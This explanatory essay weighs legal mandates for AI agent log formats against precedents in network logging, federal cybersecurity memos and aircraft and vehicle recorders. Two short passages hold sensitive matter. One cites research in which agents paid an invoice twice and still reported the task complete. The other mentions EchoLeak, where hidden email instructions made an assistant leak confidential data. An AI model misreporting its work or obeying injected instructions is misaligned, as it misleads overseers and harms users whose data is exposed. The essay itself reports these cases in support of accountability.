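# Should governments mandate a standard telemetry format for autonomous AI agents?

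## What an AI agent's log contains and what a law could fix

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human direction. Organisations already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some of these agents now deal with other organisations' agents. An agent produces a log, a time-ordered record of events. The organisation that runs the agent usually keeps this log itself, in a format that it or its software vendor chose. Whether a law should require a common format depends on what the logs contain, who holds them and what people need them for.

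Policy interest in agent logs goes back at least to January 2024, when Chan, Ezell and colleagues published *Visibility into AI Agents*. They examined three ways for outsiders to learn what agents are doing: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, monitoring while the agent runs, and activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs for use after something goes wrong. They presented these as options of varying detail and intrusiveness, and said that people needed to understand them better before using them.

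By July 2026 the general idea of making agents auditable had wide support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. According to the companion report, regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident (built so that a reader can detect later changes) and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions, but its list does not include a common format.

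### An invoice paid twice

An invented example helps explain the vocabulary. An employee at a small manufacturer tells the company's purchasing agent to buy 40 boxes of gloves for at most €2,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, agrees on a price of €1,840 and receives invoice 4471. It sends the bank a payment request, which times out. The agent looks up recent payments, finds none and pays again. Both payments go through, and the agent reports the job as done.

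*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models over 25,930 episodes in simulated services, with injected faults such as lost replies and late deliveries. When a timed-out request was still on its way, the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of episodes. Checking whether the action had already gone through did not help, because a check finds nothing until the original request arrives. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the service carries out the request only once. Offering these keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so its closing message is a poor way to detect the error.

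At the manufacturer, a program called the harness runs the agent. It passes messages to the model. When the model responds with a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the harness executes the request and returns the result. The harness usually writes the log too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging and tracing every step as one of the harness's functions.

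Telemetry is the data that running software emits about its own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source monitoring project, explains the main units. A log entry is a message with a time stamp. A span covers one piece of work and has a start and an end. A trace links all the spans of one request. In the sample records in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, all spans of a task carry the same trace identifier, and every span except the first also carries its parent span's identifier. The trace of the glove purchase would include these four spans.

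| Span | Parent | Start | End | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:02:10 | 09:15:05 | Whole purchase | Completed |
| 14 | 1 | 09:14:02 | 09:14:32 | Pay invoice 4471, €1,840 | Timeout |
| 15 | 1 | 09:14:36 | 09:14:37 | List payments to supplier | None found |
| 16 | 1 | 09:14:41 | 09:14:43 | Pay invoice 4471, €1,840 | Accepted |

Each column here is a field, meaning one named item in a record. A format is an agreed set of fields with fixed meanings and an agreed way to encode them.

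The first payment took effect at 09:15:32, ninety seconds after the harness sent it and about half a minute after the agent had finished. Every line of the log is accurate, but it records one failed payment and one successful one, so nobody could find the duplicate from the log alone.

### Four holders, four partial records

The manufacturer, the company that provides the model, the supplier and the bank each hold part of the story.

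| Holder | What its records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's harness | The employee's instruction, messages to and from the model, tool calls with arguments and results | What the bank did after the timeout; the supplier's internal steps |
| Model provider | The text that went into the model and the replies, including two requests to pay | Whether the harness executed each request, and how many times |
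| Supplier | Its own agent's side of the negotiation, the order, the invoice, two incoming payments | The buyer's spending limit; the timeout |
| Bank | Two payment instructions with accounts, amounts, times and the bank's own references | The fact that an agent sent them, and why there were two |

This split arises because whoever runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only those that concern its own service, as Chan and colleagues pointed out. The model provider's copy can also be misleading. Some client software retries a failed request without informing the model. If the harness had done so here, the model provider would have a record of only one request to pay, even though the harness had sent more than one.

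Putting the four records together is hard because the bank assigns its own reference and normally doesn't recognize the trace identifier that joins the spans inside the harness. *Trace Context*, from the web standards body W3C, defines headers that carry such an identifier from one service to the next. These headers solve the problem only if the harness sends the identifier and the bank accepts and stores it.

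Another obstacle is that model providers delete data on their own schedules. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at that time both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the manufacturer's accountant finds the second payment at the end of the quarter, the provider's copy may be gone.

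The same word in a record can also be understood in different ways. In OpenTelemetry's scheme, a span has one of three statuses (unset, error or ok), and "error" means that something went wrong in the operation. The timed-out payment would have that status even though the money moved, so a bank clerk who read "error" as "not paid" would be wrong.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs. They recommend a shared system of identities and a shared tamper-evident log in which each participant cryptographically signs its own part. They note that a signature commits the signer to a version of events but does not prove that the events took place. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus assigns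 responsibility for keeping records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. The glove purchase had no such operator, because the two companies' agents wrote to each other directly.

A shared record may not be necessary. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that deal with one another across independent organisations, proposes as a hypothesis to be tested that a shared record would let people reconstruct decisions sooner and more completely. Signed messages between the two parties, combined with durable local histories, may work equally well. If so, legislators could get most of the benefit from good local logs that share an identifier.

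Current logging practice falls short of both arrangements. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that agent logs usually record local steps in detail, but less consistently record the links between agents and the permissions under which an agent acted. The €2,000 limit, a typical case, would be somewhere in the text of the employee's instruction, where a person could find it but a simple program could not.

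### What people use the logs for

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, mentions uses for logs ranging from tuning a network to forensic analysis. Four purposes of agent logs matter most to a lawmaker, and their requirements conflict.

Debugging is the everyday use of an agent's log. An engineer who wants to know why the payment tool timed out needs a lot of detail quickly, in whatever names the team already uses. The team can delete the detail after a few weeks, and no outsider has to understand it. OpenTelemetry's primer is written for this use and defines good instrumentation as giving developers all the information they need to troubleshoot.

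An incident investigator needs much of the same detail and more, from several organisations, months later. Ezell and colleagues ask for the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, the exact version of the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the double payment, that means the text the model received after the timeout, the payment tool's instructions (including any mention of an idempotency key) and the bank's queue of pending requests. Their case study is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but left out the logs and reasoning traces that could have explained why the assistant complied. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that even the company that runs an agent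 may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply.

For routine supervision, by contrast, a regulator or auditor who checks thousands of agents wants a few facts that have the same meaning everywhere and that a computer can check. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or nobody can decide. Suppose a person must approve any payment above €1,000. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can decide whether any such payment complied, however many other events the log contains. They prove this formally and acknowledge that the result is not deep. It is the strongest technical argument for fixing fields by law, but it applies only to rules that a machine can check, so it carries little weight for questions such as whether the agent negotiated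 sensibly.

In a dispute, the log has to persuade somebody with reason to doubt it. Suppose the supplier has gone bankrupt and cannot return the second €1,840. The manufacturer blames the bank, and the bank answers that it carried out two valid instructions. Now the parties need an audit trail, a log kept so that someone other than its writer can reconstruct and judge what happened. It has to cover the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority to act was passed, here from the employee to the agent. It also has to be hard to alter. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four grades:

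- no protection at all
- a log to which the writer can only add entries
- a log in which each entry is mathematically bound to the one before, so that a change to one breaks the links after it
- a log with digital signatures that a third party can verify without relying on the original system

An engineer's debugging log can sit at the bottom of that scale and do its job perfectly well.

### Five levels of mandate

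A law can regulate agent logs at five levels. The first four build on one another. The fifth concerns where the records go, and a legislator can combine it with any of the others.

1. A duty to keep logs. The law obliges a named party to record what an agent does and to keep the record for a set time. It leaves the content to that party. The manufacturer complies with a text file that reads "09:14 payment step, 09:15 done". The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems starts from this level.

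2. A list of events to log. The law also names the kinds of event that must leave an entry, such as every tool call that moves money, every failed call and every human approval. Both attempts to pay invoice 4471 must now appear. An entry may still consist of the words "payment failed", with no amount and no invoice number.

3. Required fields with fixed meanings. The law, or a standard to which it refers, determines which items each entry must contain and defines each item. Both attempts now carry the agent's identifier, the employee for whom it acted, the invoice number, the amount and currency, the moment the request left the harness, a request identifier that the bank also stores, and an outcome with three permitted values: confirmed, refused or unknown. The harness has to enter the first attempt as unknown. The manufacturer can keep all of this in a database, a spreadsheet or a ring binder.

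4. A required encoding. The law also fixes how the fields look to a machine: the file type, the spelling of field names, the notation for times and amounts. "1.840,00 EUR" at one company and "EUR 1840.00" at another become the same string of characters, and an auditor's program can read both logs without a separate converter for each.

5. Compulsory submission to a regulator. Whoever keeps the records must send them to a regulator, or to a body that the regulator designates, on a schedule or as events occur, without waiting for a request. The manufacturer and the bank each send in the day's payment entries, and the regulator can search them for two confirmed payments against one invoice.

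A duty to hand over records when an authority asks for them is a rule about access. It is not level 5 and can accompany a law at any level.

Strictly, a mandate for a standard format means level 4, because a format includes an encoding. Much of the practical disagreement is over whether to stop at level 3. Encoding without agreed meanings achieves little. Wang and colleagues conclude, from work on converting different agents' logs into one structure, that a uniform structure does not guarantee that the contents mean the same thing. Two companies could file "status: error" in identical syntax, one for a payment the bank refused and the other for a payment whose outcome is unknown.

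The word "required" in level 3 matters as much as the definitions. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a problem with an optional field in ACP, a checkout protocol for agents. One ACP interface requires an idempotency key, but another accepts purchases without one, and in the formal model repeating such a purchase can duplicate both the payment and the order. If a log format made the request identifier optional, that field could likewise be empty when an investigator needs it.

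None of the five levels determines whom the law binds. If the law binds only the manufacturer, even a log that meets level 4 will contain one payment with an unknown outcome and one confirmed payment. To find the duplicate, someone has to compare the manufacturer's records with the bank's or the supplier's. That is possible only if the records share an identifier and the bank or supplier has kept its own.

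## How logging formats for networks and software became standard

Since the 1980s, people who run networks and software have had the manufacturer's problem of reading together logs from many machines that each write them differently. In most cases they ended up with a common format without a law requiring it. Getting from first use to an agreed specification took anywhere from a year or two to 25 years. The resulting formats are good at recording when something happened and on which machine, but much weaker at recording what happened, which is usually what an outsider cares about.

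| Format | What it records | Came into use | Formal milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog | Messages from operating systems, programs and network devices | Early 1980s | Proposed standard, 2009 |
| Common Log Format | Requests to a web server | Early 1990s | None |
| NetFlow, later IPFIX | Summaries of network traffic | 1996 | Proposed standard, 2008 |
| Common Event Expression | System and security events of any kind | Never widely | Abandoned |
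| OpenTelemetry | Traces, metrics and logs of running software | 2019 | Graduation from its foundation, 2026 |
| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework | Security events | 2022 | Version 1.0, 2023 |

### Syslog and the price of free text

Eric Allman wrote syslog at the University of California, Berkeley, so that his mail program could report what it was doing. Other programmers used it because it saved them from writing their own logging code. It came with Berkeley's version of Unix, and developers carried it to many other operating systems and devices without the involvement of any committee. Syslog was about two decades old when Lonvick (2001) documented the format in *The BSD Syslog Protocol* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Lonvick described only the behaviour he could observe in existing systems, and he stated that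 the document was not a standard of any kind.

If the harness at the glove manufacturer used this older form, the first payment attempt would leave a line like this:

```
<11>Oct 12 09:14:32 buyer-srv payagent[2210]: payment 4471 timed out after 30 s
```

The number in angle brackets is the code for the kind of program (1) multiplied by 8, plus the code for the severity (3, an error). The rest of the entry gives the time, the machine, the program with its process number, and a message worded however the programmer chose.

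A person understands the line at once, but a program that counts failed payments has to search for the words "timed out". The next vendor's software may write "no reply from bank for inv. 4471", so the program needs a separate rule for each wording. If an update changes the wording, the rule stops matching and the count of failures falls to zero, which can be mistaken for an improvement. The time stamp also lacks a year and a time zone, so an investigator who compares this line with the log of a bank in another country has to guess the time difference.

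Repairing this took the IETF more than five years. A first draft, *The syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2003), dates from December 2003, and Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, published the finished version in March 2009. In the newer form the same event could look like this:

```
<11>1 2026-10-12T09:14:32.000+02:00 buyer-srv payagent 2210 PAYFAIL [pay@32473 invoice="4471" amount="1840.00" currency="EUR" outcome="unknown"] Payment timed out after 30 s
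```

The date is now complete, a code identifies the type of message, and the brackets hold named values that a program can extract without parsing English. But the brackets are optional, and the vendor, identified here by the number 32473, chooses the names inside them. A competitor could write `inv="4471" result="timeout"` and comply just as fully. The standard addresses the IETF's stated worry that separate syslog packet formats and transport mechanisms would cause subtle incompatibilities, but it does not supply a shared vocabulary.

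The old form is still in use in 2026, 17 years after the IETF declared it obsolete. The documentation of VirtualMetric, a company that sells log-processing software, describes both forms because a product that collects syslog has to accept both.

### Web servers and routers

The Common Log Format came together much faster. In the early 1990s the developers of the first web servers, including those at the physics laboratory CERN and the US supercomputing centre NCSA, settled on one line per request so that a single statistics program could read any server's log:

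```
203.0.113.7 - anna [12/Oct/2026:09:14:02 +0200] "POST /payments HTTP/1.1" 504 0
```

From left to right, the line gives the visitor's address, an identity that almost no machine supplied (hence the hyphen), the logged-in user, the time, the request, a status code and the number of bytes sent. The code 504 means that the server gave up waiting for another server. Every web server uses 504 in this sense because web servers and browsers already needed a shared list of codes to work together, and the log format reused that list. AI agents have no equally settled list of codes for "a person approved this" or "outcome unknown", so a format for their logs would have to create one.

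The web format was rigid. It had no field for the time a request took or the page the visitor came from, and adding a field can break programs that read fields by position. A popular variant added the referring page and the browser. In 1996 W3C drafted a more flexible format, in which each log file starts with a list of its columns. Microsoft later used it in its web server, though W3C never took it beyond a working draft.

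Cisco, the leading maker of routers, introduced NetFlow in 1996 as a feature of its own products. A router using NetFlow groups packets with the same source, destination and protocol into a "flow" and exports a summary of each flow, with its start and end times and its packet and byte counts. Network operators wanted these summaries for billing, planning and spotting attacks. Early versions had fixed fields. In version 9, the router first sends a template listing the fields in the records that follow, so a collector can read record layouts it has never seen before.

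In 2004 an IETF working group compared several candidates and chose NetFlow version 9 as the basis for an open standard, IPFIX. The IETF published IPFIX in 2008 and made it a full Internet Standard in 2013. Going from product to standard took 12 years. A public registry gives every IPFIX field a number, a data type and a definition, and companies can add private fields under their own numbers. Of the older formats, IPFIX comes closest to giving fields fixed meanings. But it doesn't require particular fields, as level 3 of the mandates described earlier would, so two routers can both follow the standard and send different fields.

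### Two attempts at a common language for security events

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tried to go much further. In the late 2000s, its *Common Event Expression* project set out to create a unified language for events from any device or program. The plan covered vocabulary, encoding, transport and advice on which events to log, which is most of what a law on formats could specify.

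The project ended when its sponsor, a US government organisation, withdrew funding to focus on other priorities. MITRE stopped all work and kept the website as an archive. The closure notice contains no assessment of the design, so the project's end is not proof that a universal event language cannot work. The project depended on a single funder, and no company had enough invested in it to continue it alone. MITRE's list of ended projects also includes an overlapping one, CybOX, which ran from 2011 to 2017 and developed a language for describing observable computer events, including logging.

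Vendors created their own formats. VirtualMetric's *Field Formats* lists one each from ArcSight, IBM, Splunk and Elastic, along with formats for Microsoft's security products. ArcSight's format spread well beyond the company's own customers. But each format developed around one company's analysis product, so a customer who changes products has to translate the field names, often losing some information.

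The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is the vendors' own attempt to end this. Amazon's cloud division, Splunk and more than a dozen other companies announced it in August 2022, building on a schema developed by the security company Symantec, and released version 1.0 a year later. OCSF sorts events into classes, such as a login or a change to a file, and defines which attributes are required, recommended or optional for each class. It doesn't specify an encoding. This is nearly a pure case of level 3 and was produced without a law, which weakens the claim that only governments can get competitors to agree on required fields. However, four years is too short to call it a success, and VirtualMetric still lists it as one format among several. The required attributes also help adopters detect attacks on themselves, which they already wanted to do.

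### OpenTelemetry

Telemetry formats used to differ from tool to tool, according to OpenTelemetry's own history, so a company that had prepared its programs to send telemetry to one monitoring vendor faced a large rewrite if it wanted to switch. Two open-source projects tried to solve this. OpenTracing, from 2016, defined a common programming interface for traces. OpenCensus, which Google released in 2018, supplied ready-made libraries for traces and metrics. The two were rivals, so developers of widely shared software components had to pick one and disappoint users of the other.

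OpenTracing and OpenCensus merged into OpenTelemetry in 2019. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted OpenTelemetry that year and moved it to incubation, the middle stage, in 2021, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026). The project graduated on 21 May 2026, which means the CNCF considers it ready for widespread production use.

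By then adoption was broad. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) counts more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. APMdigest's *CNCF Announces OpenTelemetry Graduation* reports 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript interface in twelve months and names Alibaba, Bloomberg, Capital One and Anthropic among the users. The download figure is a weak measure of the number of users, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The number of contributing companies is better evidence of adoption, because each put staff time into the project.

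Vendors had a reason to join OpenTelemetry: they would no longer have to build and maintain all the collection code for every programming language themselves. They gave up some control over collection in return. According to Virtualization Review, OpenTelemetry covers how programs generate telemetry and pass it on, while vendors still compete on storage, dashboards, queries and analysis.

OpenTelemetry leaves out much of what an investigator needs. It does not specify how long a company keeps its traces, who may read them or whether anyone can alter them, and it does not require them to be complete. Companies with heavy traffic commonly keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow requests, but it may omit the particular payment an investigator is looking for.

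### GOSIP: a purchasing rule against an established rival

In the 1980s the US government tried to use its buying power to move a whole market toward a standard for network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Such standards are related to log formats but distinct from them. The government had helped pay for TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs. It also supported Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a newer family of protocols that international standards bodies were developing.

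The National Research Council (1985) noted that OSI's new transport protocol was incompatible with TCP, although partly derived from it, and that the Department of Commerce was proposing the new protocol as a standard for all federal agencies. The Council wrote that commercial products were due "soon". According to the online History of Computer Communications, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) brought together 19 government organisations in September 1986 to write a common OSI purchasing profile, known as GOSIP.

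The government adopted the profile as a federal standard, FIPS 146, on 15 February 1989 and began to enforce it on 15 August 1990. According to *GOSIP Overview*, an introduction from that period, it was binding for all purchases of new networking products and services and for major upgrades. NIST's stated objectives were to connect computers from different manufacturers, to cut costs by widening the choice of suppliers and to stimulate the development of OSI products. The third objective was a sign of trouble, because agencies had to buy from a market that the rule was supposed to help create. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) set out to clear up "often confusing points" about the rule's intent and applicability.

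TCP/IP, meanwhile, had been in use for about ten years, with working products and a huge installed base, much of it inside the federal government. A rule about new purchases did not remove those networks. In a 2022 exchange on a mailing list about internet history, one engineer suggested that a buyer with a small budget and a tight schedule would order an off-the-shelf product and justify it as such. Crocker (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, recalled that Europe, where OSI advocacy was strongest, was a major source of his company's TCP/IP revenue. Ricker (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quotes Andrew Malis, who had written a plan to move a military network from TCP/IP to OSI and was sure that it "just went on a shelf" once he had met the requirement to have a plan.

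These memories are more than 30 years old, some come from people who worked on the winning side, and Malis calls his own hazy. There is no doubt, though, that NIST revised the standard in 1995 so that agencies could choose other open protocols, including the internet's.

GOSIP is only partly comparable to a mandate for log formats. Two computers must use the same protocol at the same time to communicate, so an early buyer of OSI products had few others to connect to. A company that keeps its logs in an unpopular format can convert them later, so prescribing an unpopular encoding is less risky than the GOSIP example suggests. However, conversion cannot supply a field that a reader needs if the original log never contained it.

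### M-21-31: a logging mandate that the government withdrew

The closest precedent for a government mandate on logs is a 2021 order to US federal agencies. In 2020 investigators had discovered that attackers had entered several agencies through an update to network software from SolarWinds. The order, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), is a memorandum from the White House budget office, usually called M-21-31. It specified what agencies had to log, how long to keep the logs and the deadlines for complying, and it graded agencies on four levels. The last column below shows where agencies stood in August 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

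| Level | Main requirements | Deadline | Agencies at this level, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Most critical requirements unmet or only partly met | None | 17 |
| EL1 | Most critical logs, minimum fields, time format, protection against tampering | August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2 | Further log categories, published structure for the agency's own software | February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3 | All log categories, automated response, monitoring of user behaviour | August 2023 | 3 |

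Only part of the memorandum concerned format. Young listed minimum data for each log entry, including a device identifier, a session or transaction identifier, network addresses and a status code, with the qualification "if applicable". Usernames and commands had to appear "where appropriate". Only the time stamp had a precise notation, which had to follow one pattern down to the millisecond and include the time zone. If software produced something else, the agency had to convert the records before storing them. Agencies could design their own log structure for software they developed or commissioned, but they had to publish that structure. For web traffic logs, the memorandum called for "W3c Format", presumably the 1996 draft.

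The memorandum's main burden was the volume of data agencies had to keep. It covered dozens of kinds of log, from email filters to cloud services. For nearly all of them, agencies had to keep the data in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. They also had to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) explains that an agency was unlikely to detect a breach within 72 hours, so these copies were often not worth their cost. The cybersecurity agency CISA eventually wrote guidance on which parts of the mandate to do first.

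GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that 20 of the 23 agencies had missed the final deadline. The 17 agencies at EL0 did not necessarily have poor logs, since a failure in one component could put a whole agency at that level. Still, logging was evidently harder than other duties from the same period. All 23 agencies had substantially prepared for incidents according to a common playbook, and 16 reported that they had security monitoring on at least 80% of their computers and servers. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and poor sharing of information about threats. Eight named staffing as an obstacle to meeting the logging rules, and one official said that the responsible team would have to triple in size to meet some of the memorandum's requirements. GAO also noted that better logging may require buying more storage.

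Compliance still looked poor in May 2026, almost three years after the deadline. GAO listed all 19 of its recommendations on event logging as open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them, though this does not prove that all 19 remained unmet.

On 22 May 2026 the budget office withdrew the mandate. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) credited the mandate with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but wrote that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without clear use, had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the data became expensive to maintain and that agencies needed new AI tools to make sense of it.

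The replacement cuts the minimum retention period from 30 months to 12. It also drops the list of minimum fields and the notation for time stamps, which now need only be consistent and accurate. Instead, Vought lists what agencies must be able to do with their logs, such as determine which identity carried out an operation or how much data an incident affected. CISA followed in August 2026 with a reference architecture. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* says that under this architecture, every decision about telemetry should trace back to a concrete question that someone would need to answer during an incident. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November 2026 and that the deadline for the new "Advanced" level is in early July 2027.

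The new text has its own drafting problem. Its minimum baseline requires logs to be searchable for six months, but the "Advanced" level, the highest with a deadline, requires only three. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the minimum.

Vought's example of what failed in M-21-31 is retention, and the agencies complained about staff and technology. Neither Vought nor GAO's summary singles out the time notation or the minimum fields, though converting every device's time stamps is technical work and may have been among the difficulties. This is strong evidence against demanding everything at once, but only weak evidence against a law that fixes a few fields. The memorandum also set no fines, and it bound public bodies that depend on budgets set by others, so a private company that faces a penalty might comply sooner.

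### What separated the formats that spread

In every clear success, people were already using the software before anyone wrote a common specification. Allman's program, the first web servers, Cisco's routers and the two tracing projects were all running first, so the people who wrote the specifications could build on what worked. OSI and Common Event Expression started with a specification, in the hope that products would follow. OCSF falls in between because it began with one company's schema but had the backing of large vendors from the first day.

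The successful formats also benefited the people who had to adopt them. Web server developers got free statistics programs, and OpenTelemetry's users got the freedom to change vendors. Under M-21-31, an agency paid for storage every month but benefited only if it had a serious breach and the right log happened to show it. Broad support mattered too. A single budget decision ended Common Event Expression, whereas OpenTelemetry could lose any one of its 2,800 companies and continue.

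This gives reason to doubt that an audit trail for AI agents will emerge in the same way. A field that records who approved a payment, or whether the bank confirmed it, puts some burden on the company that keeps the log and mostly benefits an auditor, a regulator or the other side in a dispute. None of the six formats makes such fields compulsory for every action. This may be because few people asked for them before software began to make purchases, and OpenTelemetry could now easily add them to its existing system as optional fields. But none of the cases here shows companies agreeing, without outside pressure, to fill in a field that mainly helps others hold them to account.

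With GOSIP, NIST prescribed a rival to protocols that engineers already used, and the rival failed to displace them. OpenTelemetry, which already has conventions for AI agents, now holds something like the position that TCP/IP held in 1989. A law that prescribed a different format would risk the same failure, because it would have to displace OpenTelemetry. A law that adopted OpenTelemetry's format would leave that format's gaps in retention, completeness and protection against tampering in place, unless legislators filled them separately.

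## What compulsory recorders achieved in aircraft, cars and trucks

For decades, transport regulators have required records that mainly help outsiders. An airline has little everyday use for data on how hard a pilot presses a rudder pedal, and many truck drivers would rather not have their exact hours recorded. US rules for aircraft, cars and trucks all specify what a recorder must capture, but different people use the records in each case, and the results have differed too.

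| Recorder | What US law fixes | Main readers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Up to 91 items, each with a range and an accuracy | Independent investigators, after an accident | Investigators found causes and regulators ordered repairs; nobody has isolated the effect on accident rates |
| Car event data recorder | Items, accuracy and access to a reading tool, if the car has a recorder | Crash researchers, insurers, courts | Crash data became comparable across makes; no measured effect on the number of crashes |
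| Truck logging device | Items, file format and transfer to inspectors | Roadside inspectors, employers | Violations of hours rules fell by more than half; crashes did not fall |

### Flight recorders and a missing rudder reading

In the early jet age, aviation authorities began with five parameters (aviation's word for fields): acceleration, airspeed, compass heading, altitude and time, as Sparks recounts in *NTSB Seeks the Black Boxes* (2000). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later added a sixth, a mark for each moment when a pilot pressed the radio's transmit button. Air traffic control records the same transmissions, so investigators can use the marks to align the clocks of the two recordings. The manufacturer and the bank in the glove purchase had no such common reference. For aircraft types certified after September 1969, the FAA also required pitch, roll, engine thrust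 and the positions of the main controls.

Two accidents showed what the older lists lacked. In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed on its approach to Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder held five parameters, none of which described the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, reported in 1992 that it could not determine the cause. In September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, suddenly rolled left near Pittsburgh and dived almost vertically into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. It had a better recorder, but one that did not capture the positions of the rudder or the pilots' pedals.

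The heading trace showed the nose swinging sharply left, and investigators concluded that only the rudder could have turned it that way. They did not know who or what had moved the rudder. The crew had made an error if a pilot had pressed the left pedal, but the aircraft was defective if the rudder had gone left when a pilot pressed the right one. Boeing thought a pilot could have held the left pedal down, while the pilots' union blamed the aircraft. Recording two more parameters would probably have settled the dispute within days.

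Investigators instead ran simulations until the heading and roll matched the recorded values. They also studied the cockpit sounds and tested the valve that controls the rudder. They were lucky that the crew of a third 737 regained control after a similar event in 1996 and could describe it. In 1999, after more than four years, the NTSB concluded that the valve had jammed and that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. Two years later it attributed the Colorado Springs crash to the same fault.

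NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) went to the FAA five months after the Pittsburgh crash, while the investigation was still open. The NTSB wanted most existing airliners to record what the crew did with the controls and how the control surfaces moved in response. The FAA changed its rules in 1997, and airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 parameters. The current list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has 91 parameters, including the force on the rudder pedals and the status of the standby rudder valve. The FAA added the last three specifically for the 737.

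Aircraft built by October 1991 that lacked a modern unit for collecting sensor signals had to record only the first 18 parameters, and their owners had until August 2001 to comply. On aircraft with more than two engines, owners could leave out the eighteenth parameter if the existing recorder had no room for it. The FAA sets the range and accuracy of each parameter but does not prescribe one encoding for all aircraft. The airline must keep the documents that an investigator needs to convert the stored data into ordinary units. This is level 3 of the five levels of mandate described earlier, plus a duty to supply the conversion documents.

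### Who may use the recording

The NTSB cannot fine airlines or write aviation rules. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions, and often does so in its recommendations. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages and restricts the release of cockpit audio.

In the late 1980s, the FAA promised not to use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. It said it wanted to encourage operators to install voice recorders in aircraft that did not have to carry them. This is evidence from a regulator that the prospect of punishment discourages people from keeping records. Protecting recordings also means that a bereaved family cannot simply obtain the cockpit tape, and that an agency gives up some of its power to deter when it promises not to punish on the basis of a recording.

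Recorders can also fail along with the aircraft. In 1998 both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped about six minutes before it hit the sea, after a fire damaged the electrical system. The FAA later required backup power for voice recorders on newly built airliners. A log written by an agent's harness has a similar weakness, because the log stops when the harness does.

It is hard to say how many lives flight recorders have saved. Accident rates fell steeply as recorders improved, but over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, realistic simulators and terrain warning systems. Every large airliner carries a recorder, so there is no comparison group. The recorder's contribution is clearer in the 737 case, where the heading trace helped investigators identify the valve, Boeing redesigned it, and the FAA ordered airlines to replace it across the fleet. The recorder was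 necessary or close to necessary for that fix, but so were an investigator able to pursue the question for four years and a regulator able to order the replacement.

### Cars: a standard for recorders that the law does not require

A car's event data recorder is usually part of the unit that fires the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them when it detects a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US car safety regulator, created Part 563 of the federal transport regulations, which sets uniform requirements for the accuracy, collection, storage, survivability and retrievability of crash data. But it applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, and it doesn't require carmakers to install one.

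A carmaker that installs a recorder must record 15 basic items, including speed, throttle, whether the driver was braking, whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. One item shows whether the recorder finished writing the file, so a reader can tell a short record from an interrupted one. As with aircraft, the rule lets the manufacturer choose how to store the data in memory, but the carmaker must make sure that a tool for reading them is commercially available within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale.

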